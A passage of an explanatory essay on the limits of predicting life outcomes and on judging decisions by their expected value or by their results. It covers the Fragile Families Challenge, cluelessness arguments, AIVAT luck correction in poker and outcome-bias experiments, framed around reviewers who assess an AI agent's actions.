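The teams used different methods but made similar predictions. For every outcome, even the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best one was to the truth. The size of an error depended mostly on the family and very little on the method. It is therefore hard to blame the low scores on any one team's lack of skill. But all the teams had the same data, so they would all have missed anything it left out, such as the genetic and geographic information, all of which the organisers had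 removed to protect the families' privacy.

The hardest families to predict were usually those far from the average, such as those whose child had unusually high or low grades. This is partly because a model with little useful information predicts something close to the average for nearly everyone, so it makes its largest errors on extreme cases, whether or not someone else could have foreseen them.

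Sara McLanahan, one of the organisers, said that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack some important variables, and that it was too early to tell which, according to Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2020).

### Asking the families

To find out why the predictions failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 73 people from 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They focused on GPA and chose many children whose grades were far above or below the best algorithm's prediction.

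They divide the error in two. Imagine all the children whose answers to every survey question are identical. An algorithm has to give them all the same prediction, and the best it can do is to predict their average grade. So

expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the variance in grades among children with identical data. Learning error is the squared gap between the algorithm's prediction and those children's true average grade. The formula splits error the same way as the earlier Brier score formula, but uses the survey answers in place of everything the best-informed forecaster could know.

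A girl the researchers call Bella is an example of irreducible error. Her parents had both finished high school, married soon after she was born, and held steady jobs. The algorithm predicted that she would have a GPA of 3.06. But after the last survey used for the prediction, her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. Bella's actual GPA was 1.50, and she later dropped out of school.

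Learning error comes from the algorithm rather than the child's life, so the interviews contain no equivalent story about it. Lundberg and colleagues explain it with arithmetic. If each of the 12,942 variables were a yes-or-no question, there would be 2<sup>12,942</sup> possible sets of answers, a number with almost 3,900 digits. The algorithms learned from 2,121 children with known grades. If an expert cut the list to 1,000 variables and allowed them to interact only in pairs, the algorithm would still have to estimate 500,500 numbers, or about 236 for every child.

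Adding more children to the data reduces only the learning error. Adding questions reduces the irreducible error, but it can increase the learning error because there are more combinations of answers to learn about. Lundberg and colleagues do not estimate how large either error was in the Challenge.

"Irreducible" is also misleading here, since it means only that no better algorithm could remove the error using the same survey answers. Some of the error the researchers call irreducible is forecaster error. The algorithm predicted a GPA of 3.04 for a girl they call Lola, but her actual GPA was 3.75. An elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities, and her grandparents had helped her get into a better school. A survey could have asked about such people. Another girl, Hennessey, described her relationship with her mother as "not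 very close", the lowest of four options, but they fought physically and her mother sometimes called the police. A finer scale might have separated her from children with milder problems, and perhaps brought the predicted GPA of 2.71 closer to her actual 1.25.

Bella's case is a better candidate for intrinsic unpredictability, at least six years ahead. But a forecaster who visited the family just after her father's death would have had good reason to expect trouble at school. Similarly, a boy called Charles had a poor term when he attended his online school from the basement, where he often played video games. Nobody could have recorded that in a survey when he was nine, but his mother noticed it soon enough to send him back upstairs, and his grades recovered.

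These stories are plausible, but they are weak evidence about causes. Someone who looks for an explanation of a surprising grade will usually find one, and other children lose a parent without failing at school. As a precaution, the researchers included children whose grades matched the prediction, and the main interviewer did not know the predicted or actual grades. But the families knew how things had turned out. The interviews also did not produce a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions overall, which suggests that the missing information differs from child to child.

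### Running the same history more than once

Researchers can't raise Bella again to see whether her grades would fall a second time, but they can rerun something smaller, such as the rise of a hit song. In the Music Lab experiment, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006, separate groups of listeners chose from the same songs and produced different hits.

This kind of evidence is stronger than a low score in a prediction contest, which may only mean that the contestants lacked data or skill. If the same songs produce different hits in two groups, a forecaster who knows everything about the songs but nothing that distinguishes the groups must make the same forecast for both, and will be wrong about at least one, however skilled they are. Lorenz used the same reasoning about two skies that give the same readings on every instrument but lead to different weather.

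Outcomes can become unforeseeable when popularity feeds on itself. If listeners can see what others have chosen, a song that gets a few early listeners by chance attracts more of them, and its final lead may have little to do with its quality. Small accidents at the start then decide the result, much as small errors do in a chaotic system.

Even so, the groups contained different people, and someone who knew the tastes of the first few listeners in each group might have predicted some of the differences in which songs became hits. The experiment therefore shows what one can't predict from the songs alone, which are usually all that a record company has before a release. It doesn't show that hits are pure luck, since a good song may have a better chance in every group without being certain to win in any.

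### How far a post will spread

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) looked for the limit with much more data. They tried to predict how many times Twitter users would repost a link. Many earlier studies had used a post's early performance to predict how it would do later. Martin and colleagues used only information available before the post went out, though this could include how earlier posts of the same link had done. An overseer who sets a reward before seeing any results also has only the information available beforehand.

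They collected 852 million posts from February 2015, each linking to one of 100 popular English-language websites. They trained models on the first three weeks of posts and tested them on the last week. With only information about the content, including the link's past success, R² stayed well below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, brought it to nearly 0.2. Adding how often people had reposted that user's earlier posts raised it to 0.42, or 0.48 for the posts with complete data. The user's past success alone did almost as well as all the information together.

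Martin and colleagues infer that much of the remaining variation comes from chance rather than a poor model. They may be right, but crude measures of content would also produce this result. They assigned each link to one of 100 topics using the words in its title, which is a poor way to tell whether a joke is funny. They acknowledge that better information or models might improve the score.

To see what better information could achieve, they simulated a network of 7 million users. A first user posts something, each of that user's followers has a fixed chance of passing it on, and the process repeats until nobody new reposts it. Suppose that a user has 1,000 followers and each has a 0.2% chance of reposting. The average is two reposts, but about one post in seven gets none and about one in 19 gets five or more, although the user and the quality of the posts are the same every time. Martin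 and colleagues ran 1,000 such cascades for each combination of 10,000 first users and 800 levels of quality, or 8 billion in all. The best possible forecaster then scores

R² = 1 − (average variance for a given user and quality) / (total variance)

Quality here means how many new people, on average, each person who shares a post passes it to. When all posts were equally good, at a level that matched Twitter's average cascade size, the best possible score was 0.93. The forecaster knew exactly who posted first and how good the post was, so the remaining 7% was chance. When quality varied by 15% from post to post, the best possible score fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew each post's quality. Martin and colleagues think this happened because the better posts sometimes spread very widely, and very large cascades vary the most.

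Small errors in the forecaster's knowledge also reduced the accuracy of predictions. In one set of runs, again with equally good posts, R² was 0.8 when the forecaster's estimates of quality were typically off by 20%, and below 0.6 when off by 30%.

The simulated ceilings depend on what "perfect knowledge" includes. The forecaster knows the first user and the quality of the post, but whether any particular follower reposts it is random because the researchers programmed it that way. Whether a real follower reposts depends on things like whether they are awake and whether they have just seen the same joke elsewhere. The simulation shows how much uncertainty remains if such individual choices are unknowable, but it can't establish whether they are unknowable. The 0.60 figure is also not an estimate for Twitter, since nobody knows how much the quality of real posts varies, and the simulated network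 is far simpler than the real one.

### Can anyone know where the ceiling is?

Yan and Rahal (2025), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue against concluding from such results that life is unpredictable, because what counts as irreducible error depends on what researchers have measured, and that keeps changing. They divide prediction error into four parts, which come from inadequate information about the person, mistakes in recording the outcome, an imperfect model, and genuine chance. As an example of recording mistakes, all six outcomes in the Challenge were self-reported, so a child who misremembered a grade would have made the prediction look better or worse than it was.

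Only the last part is intrinsic, and Yan and Rahal say nobody can measure it without first removing the others. Nobody can be sure of having removed them completely, so nobody can know how close a prediction is to the ceiling. Yan and Rahal think life trajectories might one day be trivial to predict, and point to work with administrative records and children's essays that they say is beginning to reach high accuracy. They also concede that chance may play a large role, that some data may be impossible to collect, and that someone's vote is harder to predict three elections ahead than at the next one.

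They are right that a low score does not establish an intrinsic limit, and Lola's neighbour and Hennessey's survey answer illustrate their point well. But the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Salganik and colleagues say that their result applies to six outcomes, one study and one group of people, and Lundberg and colleagues define irreducible error as fixed only for a given task. The Challenge does establish a practical limit. Hundreds of researchers with unusually rich data could not predict these outcomes well six years ahead, so a social worker with less information should not expect to either.

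Yan and Rahal's argument also gives no reason to think that the ceiling is high, since it would apply equally to a die and to a comet. It is less persuasive where researchers can repeat a situation, because then they can show that no forecaster with a given set of information could have done better. An overseer who has to decide this afternoon whether to approve an action needs to know what someone could find out today more than what science may eventually be able to measure.

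### Later attempts with more data

The Challenge took place in 2017, before today's large language models, but results from newer methods and larger datasets have also been mostly discouraging so far. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) applied a single method to nearly 500 outcomes in education, finances, health and social relationships. The poor predictions across so many outcomes make it less likely that the original six were just an unlucky choice.

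*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (2026) describes PreFer, a Dutch contest to predict whether people aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. Participants could use government records on the whole population of the Netherlands, or a survey with 1,382 people whose outcomes were known. The survey also covered health, values, relationships and whether people intended to have children. Sivak and Stulp, who organised the contest, say the entries ranged from simple statistical models to a fine-tuned large language model.

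Sivak and Stulp (2026), in *Are births predictable with linked survey and register data*, found that even the best predictions were only modestly accurate. Predictions from the survey were slightly better than those from the government register, even though the survey covered far fewer people, and combining the two helped a little. They conclude that a shortage of cases is probably not the main problem, and that the modest accuracy may reflect the inherent unpredictability of life. But the survey's small advantage also fits Yan and Rahal's view that what researchers measure matters, since a government register does not record whether a couple wants a baby.

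Births also have a known source of chance, because conception and the survival of a fetus are partly random even for couples trying to have a child. This sets an upper limit on accuracy, but even the best models fell below it, so biological chance can't account for all of their error. The rest could come from missing information, poor use of the available information, or events such as a separation that nobody could have foreseen.

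Language models may still change this. *LifeSentence* (2026) turns each event in a person's life into a short description and trains an existing language model to predict what comes next. The hope is that the model has already learned how education, jobs and health relate to one another, and so needs fewer cases to learn from. That would reduce learning error, but the model would still have no information about a death that has not happened yet. No one appears to have published a test of a language model on the six Challenge outcomes.

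### Averages are easier

Group averages may be predictable even where individual lives are not. Lundberg and colleagues point out that researchers can estimate a group's average well even if its members' outcomes vary widely. Martin and colleagues describe an earlier Twitter study whose model explained only about a third of the variation in size between individual cascades. But when posts were grouped by predicted size, the average predicted sizes matched the actual averages almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.98.

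Martin and colleagues take this as a sign that the individual errors come partly from chance, but it isn't good evidence for that, since a forecaster who gives a 60% chance of rain every day can also be right on average. It does mean that a forecaster who can't say how far one post will spread may still know how far such posts spread on average, and someone choosing a policy for thousands of posts may need nothing more.

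## Should an action be judged by its expected value or by what happened?

Someone who can predict averages but not single cases will make some good decisions that end badly. Suppose a bet on one roll of a fair die pays $20 on anything from one to five and loses $40 on a six. Its expected value is 5/6 × 20 − 1/6 × 40, or $10, so anyone who wants the money and can afford the loss should accept. One time in six, they will lose $40. Someone who declines just before a six comes up ends up $40 better off than if they had accepted, even though accepting was the better decision.

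*Instrumental Judgment and Expectational Consequentialism*, an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, argues that a choice like this is still good when it turns out badly. We assess decisions to influence later ones, and the player should accept if the friend offers the same bet tomorrow. The essay adds the condition that the player judged the probabilities about right, and the six could be the first sign of a loaded die.

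### A choice that is certain not to be the best

In the die bet, accepting will probably turn out to be the better option. The philosopher Frank Jackson described a harder case in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (1991). A doctor, Jill, is treating John for a minor but troublesome skin complaint. Drug B would partly cure him. One of drugs A and C would cure him completely and the other would kill him, but Jill cannot tell which is which. *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (Smith, 2011) traces the structure of the case to a 1980 book by Donald Regan and uses the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's payoffs.

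| Treatment | Possible results | Expected value | What would in fact happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | Cure (50) or death (−100), equally likely | −25 | 50 |
| Drug B | Partial cure (40) | 40 | 40 |
| Drug C | Cure (50) or death (−100), equally likely | −25 | −100 |
| No drug | Permanent illness (0) | 0 | 0 |

Jill should clearly give drug B, even though she knows beforehand that one of A and C would work better. A hospital that graded its doctors by how close they came to the best possible result would mark Jill down every time. Among doctors who chose between A and C by tossing a coin, half would get top marks and the other half would kill their patients.

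If a test could identify the safe drug, it would raise Jill's expected value from 40 to 50, so the test would be worth up to 10 points. A doctor who skips an easy test and gives drug B has lost those 10 points through forecaster error. If no such test exists, drug B is the best choice anyone could make.

### The case for actual consequences

Some philosophers nevertheless hold that drug A was the right treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines actual consequentialism as the view that an act's rightness depends only on its actual consequences, rather than its foreseen, foreseeable or likely ones. The view has some appeal, since what matters to John is whether he recovers, and drug A would have cured him.

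Its defenders can agree that Jill should choose drug B, but they reply that guiding a choice is a different task from assessing it afterwards. To guide Jill, we can use only what she knows when she chooses, while to assess her choice we can also use everything that comes to light later. On this view, Jill's choice was sensible but turned out not to be the right one.

Zimmerman objects that this gives Jill two answers to one question, what she ought to do. He argues that a conscientious person never deliberately does what she believes to be wrong. Since a conscientious doctor would give drug B, he concludes that giving it can't be wrong and that the right act must be the one with the highest expected value.

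Smith rejects this argument because it would also rule out expected value as the standard. She describes another doctor, Harry, whose patient has a tremor. The worst possible result has a value of −30 without treatment, and −110 and −160 with the two available treatments. Harry doesn't know any of the probabilities, but a reliable colleague tells him that doing nothing does not have the highest expected value. Smith says that a conscientious doctor might still do nothing, to avoid the risk of disaster. By Zimmerman's reasoning, the right standard would then be to avoid the worst possible result, which Smith calls a wild conclusion.

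Harry's case is less of a problem for expected value. The colleague has probabilities that Harry lacks. With the figures Smith suggests, doing nothing would be worth −24 and one of the treatments 7. But Harry, much like Jill, doesn't know which treatment that is, and the other might be terrible, so doing nothing could still have the highest expected value given what he knows.

However "right" is defined, someone who has to approve an action in advance can't judge it by its actual consequences. Someone looking back can, but has to compare them with what would have happened otherwise. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, argues that there is often no fact about what would have happened. If someone helps an old lady across the street instead of going to the pub, the trip to the pub never happened and has no consequences. If the world contains real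 chance, it is neither true that the first coin tossed after that trip would have landed heads nor true that it would have landed tails. If the world is deterministic, "going to the pub" still doesn't specify the millisecond of arrival, and a difference of a millisecond may change who is born later.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to add up all future consequences, but it matters much less over a few hours. An engineer can usually establish whether a payment service would have stayed up that afternoon without a particular change, and Hájek himself considers rescuing the view by limiting it to short-term, less specific consequences. The other two use probabilities in place of what would have happened.

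### Effects that no one can trace

In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman argued that untraceable effects are a problem for any theory that judges actions by their consequences. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* summarise the argument, many actions affect who is born later, and their effects then spread so widely that the foreseeable ones are "a drop in the ocean".

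Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, explains how this can happen with even a trivial act. Someone who stops to help an old lady across the road runs a little late for the rest of the way home, and she runs a little earlier or later than she would have alone. Both of them then slightly delay or hurry other people. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a few seconds' difference is enough to change which sperm fertilises the egg. A different child is then born, who lives a different life and has different descendants.

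Greaves argues that these effects don't fade over time, because the number of people affected grows with each generation, and that the good and bad effects don't fully cancel. If n effects each add or subtract one unit at random, the typical size of their total grows with the square root of n. Suppose that helping the old lady does one unit of good and also has 10,000 untraceable effects of one unit each. Those effects will total about 80 units on average, in one direction or the other, so the chance that helping turns out better overall is about 50.4%.

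The expected value still favours helping by exactly one unit. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping does. The two stories deserve the same probability, so they cancel in the expected value, even though the actual effects do not cancel. Nobody can calculate the total expected value of either act, but comparing them requires only the difference. Greaves makes this point against the philosopher Fred Feldman, who doubts that expected value makes consequentialism any easier to apply.

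Lenman objects that this reasoning relies on the principle of indifference, by which we give two possibilities equal probability if we have no more reason to believe one than the other. The principle can lead to contradictory probabilities. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf and we know nothing about its colour. The chance of red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but much lower if they are red, blue, green, yellow and so on.

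Greaves concedes that the principle fails as a general rule, but thinks abandoning it everywhere would be an overreaction. Without some version of it, we couldn't criticise someone who was 90% confident, for no reason, that helping old ladies produces dictators. Medical researchers also rely on something like it when they interpret a trial without assuming beforehand that the drug works. The stories about the old lady come in precisely matched pairs, so the principle is about as safe to use there as anywhere.

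The cancellation fails when there are specific reasons on both sides, a situation Greaves calls complex cluelessness. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bednets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators count the young children whose deaths the nets prevent. But saving children also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Outside funding for health care might also weaken the pressure on governments to provide it. These arguments don't mirror each other, and there is no agreed way to weigh them.

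Greaves suggests that someone in this position may need a set of probability estimates instead of one. Suppose the direct benefit of a donation is one unit, and reasonable estimates of its side effects range from −3 to +2. The expected value lies anywhere from −2 to +3, so the donor can't tell whether giving is better than not giving. Under one rule she considers, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better on every estimate, so both giving and not giving are permissible. Under a stricter rule, neither is. The rule she finds most promising makes it indeterminate which of them is permissible, which explains the donor's discomfort but doesn't help the donor decide.

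Greaves notes that decisions about going to war or choosing a degree course have the same structure, and that most people make them without feeling paralysed. She therefore leaves open how serious the problem is. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a more serious problem than she believes.

The distinction seems useful for separating forecaster error from intrinsic unpredictability. We could learn more about how child mortality affects birth rates, and economists have tried, but no research would let us predict which child will be conceived because someone helped an old lady across the road. Similarly, a reviewer may see good arguments both for and against replacing an old software library, and a study of past replacements might help the reviewer weigh them. At least part of complex cluelessness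 is therefore forecaster error, though research may not settle the question before someone has to choose.

### When an outcome is evidence

A judge who knows everything the decider knew, and understands it at least as well, learns nothing about the quality of the decision from its outcome. Anyone who has seen Jill's evidence can judge her choice before John takes the drug, although the result often sways people. An outcome is useful evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decider knew, or doubts the probabilities they both used.

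In the example of the renamed database field, the risk of an outage was 1% after a search that found nothing and 10.9% without a search. Suppose a manager sees that a change has shipped and thinks the reviewer is equally likely to have searched or not. If the service then goes down, the probability that the reviewer searched falls to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.109), or about 8%. If the service stays up, it rises only to 53%, because most changes work even when nobody searches.

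Now suppose that unrelated faults take the service down after 30% of changes instead of 1%. A change then fails 30% of the time with a search and 37% without one. Searching still prevents a good many outages, but a single outage lowers the manager's estimate of the chance that the reviewer searched only from 50% to 45%. The manager would learn far more by asking the reviewer or looking at the search log.

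### How many outcomes it takes

Luck averages out over many trials, but slowly. Suppose one action succeeds 50% of the time and another 55%, and each attempt scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. The actions' expected values differ by 0.05, and the outcomes of each have a standard deviation of about 0.5. With n trials of each action, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of about 0.5 × √(2/n).

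Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). For that, the real difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84, or 2.80, standard errors. Solving for n gives

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5² / 0.05² ≈ 1,570

So it takes about 1,570 trials of each action, or 3,140 in all. A difference of 0.2 would need only about 100 trials of each, and a difference of 0.01 about 39,000. The trials also have to be independent. If one power failure ruins 50 changes at once, the manager learns little more from the 50 failures than from one.

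Poker shows how many outcomes it can take to tell skill from luck. In 2015, four professionals played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico, which lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a forced bet that sets the stakes). Poker professionals consider that a huge margin, but Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) report in *AIVAT* that the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

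### Subtracting the luck

Burch and colleagues developed a way to reach a conclusion from fewer hands. It builds on an earlier method, called MIVAT, that corrects each result for the cards the player received:

corrected result = actual result + (average value of all possible deals − value of the actual deal)

Suppose a player is equally likely to get good cards, worth 10 chips on average, or poor cards, worth −10, so the average deal is worth zero. The player wins 12 chips with good cards and then loses 7 with poor cards. The correction subtracts 10 from the first result and adds 10 to the second, leaving gains of 2 and 3. The raw results differ by 19 chips, but the corrected ones differ by only 1.

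The values of the deals are estimates, and they can be wrong without favouring either player. If the player had assumed that good and poor cards were worth 6 and −6, the corrections would still average zero over many hands, because each kind of deal comes up half the time. They would remove less of the luck, leaving results of 6 and −1.

AIVAT also corrects for the player's own random choices. Good poker players randomise some decisions, such as when to bluff, and a bluff may come at a lucky or unlucky moment. If the evaluator knows how likely the player was to make each choice, the same formula works for choices as for cards. AIVAT also averages over all the hands the player might have held, weighted by how likely each one is given the player's actions. This works because the opponent couldn't see the player's cards and would have acted the same way whichever hand the player held. The averaging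 doesn't require knowing the opponent's strategy.

Burch and colleagues tested AIVAT on a million games of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em that a program played against itself. The standard deviation of the raw results was 25.96 chips per game. Correcting for the cards alone reduced it to 21.29, and AIVAT reduced it to 8.10. The number of trials needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so an evaluator using AIVAT needs about a tenth as many hands. The same reduction would cut the 1,570 trials in the earlier calculation to about 153.

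The reduction depends on how well the evaluator estimates the value of each position. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny version of poker for which the team had nearly perfect estimates, AIVAT used one player's strategy to remove 99.8% of the standard deviation. When one player raised and called at random, the estimates fitted the game less well, and the reduction was between 48% and 75%. *Search in Imperfect Information Games (2021)* reports that the method worked even better for the poker program DeepStack than in the original hold'em test.

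The correction can change who appears to have won. Pluribus, another program, played 10,000 hands of six-player poker against professionals. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) lists its raw result as a loss of 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 88. After AIVAT, the result was a gain of 48, with a standard error of 25. Someone judging Pluribus by its raw result would have called it a losing player, although a loss of that size could easily have been bad luck.

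Kim and Sandholm also show how to abuse the method. After seeing the results, they chose estimated values for the positions that made the corrected results vary as little as possible. All 14 players, including Pluribus, then appeared to have won more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. By choosing other values, they could make any given player appear to have won, or to have lost, with overwhelming statistical significance. They conclude that an evaluator has to fix the estimates before seeing the data, and stress that they are not disputing the Pluribus result. A manager who decides what counts as bad luck only after an outage can likewise reach any verdict.

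### Why most actions have no such record

Luck is unusually easy to correct for in poker, because the rules specify every chance event, the deck determines its probability, and the outcome is recorded. Even so, correcting for the cards alone may not be enough. Kim and Sandholm could do only that, because they did not have Pluribus's strategy. An established method reduced the standard error from 88 to 85, while the evaluators who knew how Pluribus made its random choices reached 25.

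Some real events come close to this. If a power supply fails just after a software change, a team could use the log and the usual failure rate to correct a reviewer's record. But nobody has a list of all the ways customers might have reacted to the outage, let alone the probability and estimated cost of each.

The correction also assumes that the action didn't affect the probability of the chance event. How someone plays doesn't change which cards are dealt, but a software change may cause a power supply to fail by doubling its load. If the team subtracts that failure as bad luck, it removes the consequence that the reviewer should have foreseen. To avoid this, the team has to know how the change affected the chance of a failure, which is often what it hoped to learn from the outcome.

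## Why do people rate the same decision differently after a good or bad result?

When someone loses $40 on the die bet, even friends who know the odds may well say it was a mistake to take it. Outcome bias means rating the same decision, made on the same information, higher or lower because of how it turned out. People who review an AI agent's actions after an incident are especially prone to it, because they usually know something went wrong before they open the log.

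Hindsight bias is a different mistake, the belief after an event that it was predictable. *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a 1975 demonstration by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, who told people how a situation had ended and asked what probability others would have given that ending without knowing it. Their answers were higher than the probabilities given by people who didn't know it. After an outage, a reviewer with hindsight bias thinks the outage was likely all along, while a reviewer with outcome bias may accept that the risk was only 1% and still rate the decision lower because of the outage.

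### Five experiments

Baron and Hershey told people the probabilities in order to measure outcome bias separately. In their first experiment, 20 students read 15 medical cases. In one, a 55-year-old man has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The operation succeeds in one version of the case, and the man dies in another. The students rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable).

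The next three experiments used a wider scale, from 30 to −30. The table gives one example from each of the four.

| Experiment | People | Decision | Rating after a good result | Rating after a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Physician chooses heart surgery | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 41 | Physician chooses heart surgery | 19.9 | 15.7 |
| 3 | 40 | Man gambles on an 80% chance of $300 | 7.5 | −6.5 |
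| 4 | 29 | Physician chooses heart surgery, with stricter instructions | 18.6 | 15.6 |

In the third experiment, the man could have taken a guaranteed $200 instead of gambling. The gamble was worth $240 on average, so it was a reasonable choice for anyone who could accept the risk. When he took the $200, the students rated his choice 15.1 if he would have lost the gamble and only 9.3 if he would have won.

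Most of the students agreed that the result should not affect their rating of a decision. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight people in the first experiment, and seven agreed while one was unsure. In the fourth experiment, 29 of 33 people agreed, and the table includes only those 29.

### Are people just inferring hidden facts?

People who rate a physician's decision lower after the patient dies might be reasoning sensibly if they suspect that the physician knew something they don't. Perhaps the physician ignored a warning sign that the story left out, or was a clumsy surgeon. The first experiment gives this defence some support, because the bias was larger when the physician made the decision (0.80 points) than when the patient did (0.48).

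In their fourth experiment, Baron and Hershey tried to rule out the possibility that students took a good result as evidence of the physician's knowledge or surgical skill. They told the students that the physician had no more relevant information than they did, that nobody could have discovered any more, and that someone else performed the operation. The students still rated decisions with good results 2.9 points higher on average than those with bad results. They also predicted that the lucky physicians would be about 3 points more competent in future, on a 100-point scale.

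For the same surgery cases, the gap between ratings after good and bad results was smaller with the stricter instructions than in the second experiment. It fell from 4.2 points to 3.0 for heart surgery and from 5.7 to 2.3 for liver surgery. The groups were small and contained different people, so this is only weak evidence that part of the earlier effect came from guesses about the physician's knowledge or skill.

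In the gambles, the students could infer even less from the result. Baron and Hershey told them that a fair roulette wheel decided it and that the man knew nothing more than they did, so losing revealed nothing about how well he had chosen.

In the fifth experiment, a sensible inference would have led people to rate the decision higher after a bad result. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them, with a red card paying each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown mix. In one version, the classmate drew from the mystery deck, won, and then switched to the half-red deck. In another, the classmate lost and then switched. Drawing a red card suggests that the mystery deck contains more red cards, which is a reason to stay with it, while drawing a black card is a reason to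 leave. Switching was therefore a better choice after a loss than after a win.

The students preferred the winning classmate. Of the 29 who read that the classmate won, 13 became more willing to let that person choose for them again and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read that the classmate lost, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. Each student read only one version, so they could not have guessed that the experiment was about results by comparing the two.

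People may still have doubted what the experimenters told them. Baron and Hershey reply that a judge who disbelieves the stated facts for no good reason is also biased.

### A larger replication

Baron and Hershey's first experiment, in 1988, had only 20 participants, too few to estimate the size of the effect well. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment's heart-surgery case with 692 people recruited online. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. Each student in the 1988 experiment had rated both versions of every case, and many said they remembered their first answer and repeated it. Aiyer and colleagues showed each person only one version.

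On the same scale from 3 to −3, people rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. They rated the patient's decision 1.76 and 0.90. Psychologists often compare effects between studies using Cohen's d, which is the gap divided by the typical spread of the ratings. It was 1.10 for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, compared with 0.53 and 0.21 in 1988. This comparison is rough because the design changed, so the replication is better evidence that the effect exists than that it is twice as large as people thought.

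*Twin-2K-500* (2025) reports a similar result for the same case in a survey of over 2,000 people. The average rating was 1.66 after a success and 0.88 after a death. The paper's wording suggests that people who read about the death were told the operation killed 2% of patients, while the others were told 8%. If so, the clearly better decision got the lower rating.

Unlike the students in 1988, most people in Aiyer and colleagues' study thought results should count. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), the average answer was above 4 in every group. Only 44 people answered 1 or 2, and even they rated the decision 0.75 points higher after a success.

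The 1988 students had just rated pairs of cases that differed only in the result, so they may have easily seen that the result was irrelevant. Many in the fourth experiment admitted that they had not thought about the role of results until Baron and Hershey asked. The people in the replication each read only one version of the story, and it did not say that the physician knew nothing beyond what it described, so some of them may have had a good reason to consider the result. A company that wants its reviewers to rate decisions only on the information available at the time probably has to tell them that, since many people will assume that results count too.

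Neither study included people who were not told the result, so it is unclear whether a success raises the rating, a failure lowers it, or both.

### Where the bias comes from

Baron and Hershey suggest that a result draws attention to the arguments it illustrates. A death on the operating table makes the risk of death seem a stronger reason not to operate, even to someone trying to judge the decision as it looked beforehand. They tested this in their second experiment by asking people how important various arguments were. When the physician had chosen surgery, people gave more weight to the arguments for it after a success than after a failure. They didn't do this when the patient had chosen, or in cases about diagnostic tests. Their ratings of those decisions still showed outcome bias, so attention can explain only part of the effect.

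People may also apply a useful rule where it doesn't work. Bad results often come from bad decisions, so it makes sense to judge a decision by its result when you know nothing else about it. A few participants treated luck as a personal quality. One wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

Aiyer and colleagues found that people were slightly more likely to think others would have made the same choice when that choice had turned out well. They estimate that this accounts for roughly 15% of the bias. They had not planned that analysis, and they call the result a very early indication.

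### Doctors, coaches and investors

Experts judging real work show the same tendency. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, gave 112 practising anaesthesiologists 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had harmed a patient. For each case, they wrote a second version that changed only the injury, from temporary to permanent or the reverse. The reviewers were less likely to call the same care appropriate when the injury was permanent. The cases came from a project that studies insurance claims to make anaesthesia safer. That project relies on reviewers to judge whether substandard care contributed to an injury (APSF, *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*), so biased ratings could distort its conclusions.

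Aiyer and colleagues also describe a 2015 study by Lefgren, Platt and Price, who found that basketball coaches were more likely to change their strategy after a loss, even a narrow one. Losing by one point gives a coach almost the same evidence about the players as winning by one. Coaches also know why they chose their line-up, so they don't need the score to work out what they knew when they chose it.

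Aiyer and colleagues also cite an experiment by König-Kersting and others, in which people's trust in someone who had invested for them depended on the investment's result, although chance alone had determined it.

### What reduces it

Knowing that results shouldn't count is not enough to keep them from affecting a rating. Four of the eight students Baron and Hershey questioned in the first experiment said they had ignored the results, but all four had given higher ratings after successes, by averages ranging from 0.29 to 1.43 points.

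The surest way to keep a result from affecting a rating is to record the rating before anyone knows the result. Doing so may also make later ratings less likely to change. In the first experiment, students gave both versions of a case the same rating 46% of the time, and many said they did so because they remembered their earlier answer. That may be one reason the result had a larger effect on ratings in the replication, where nobody had an earlier answer to repeat.

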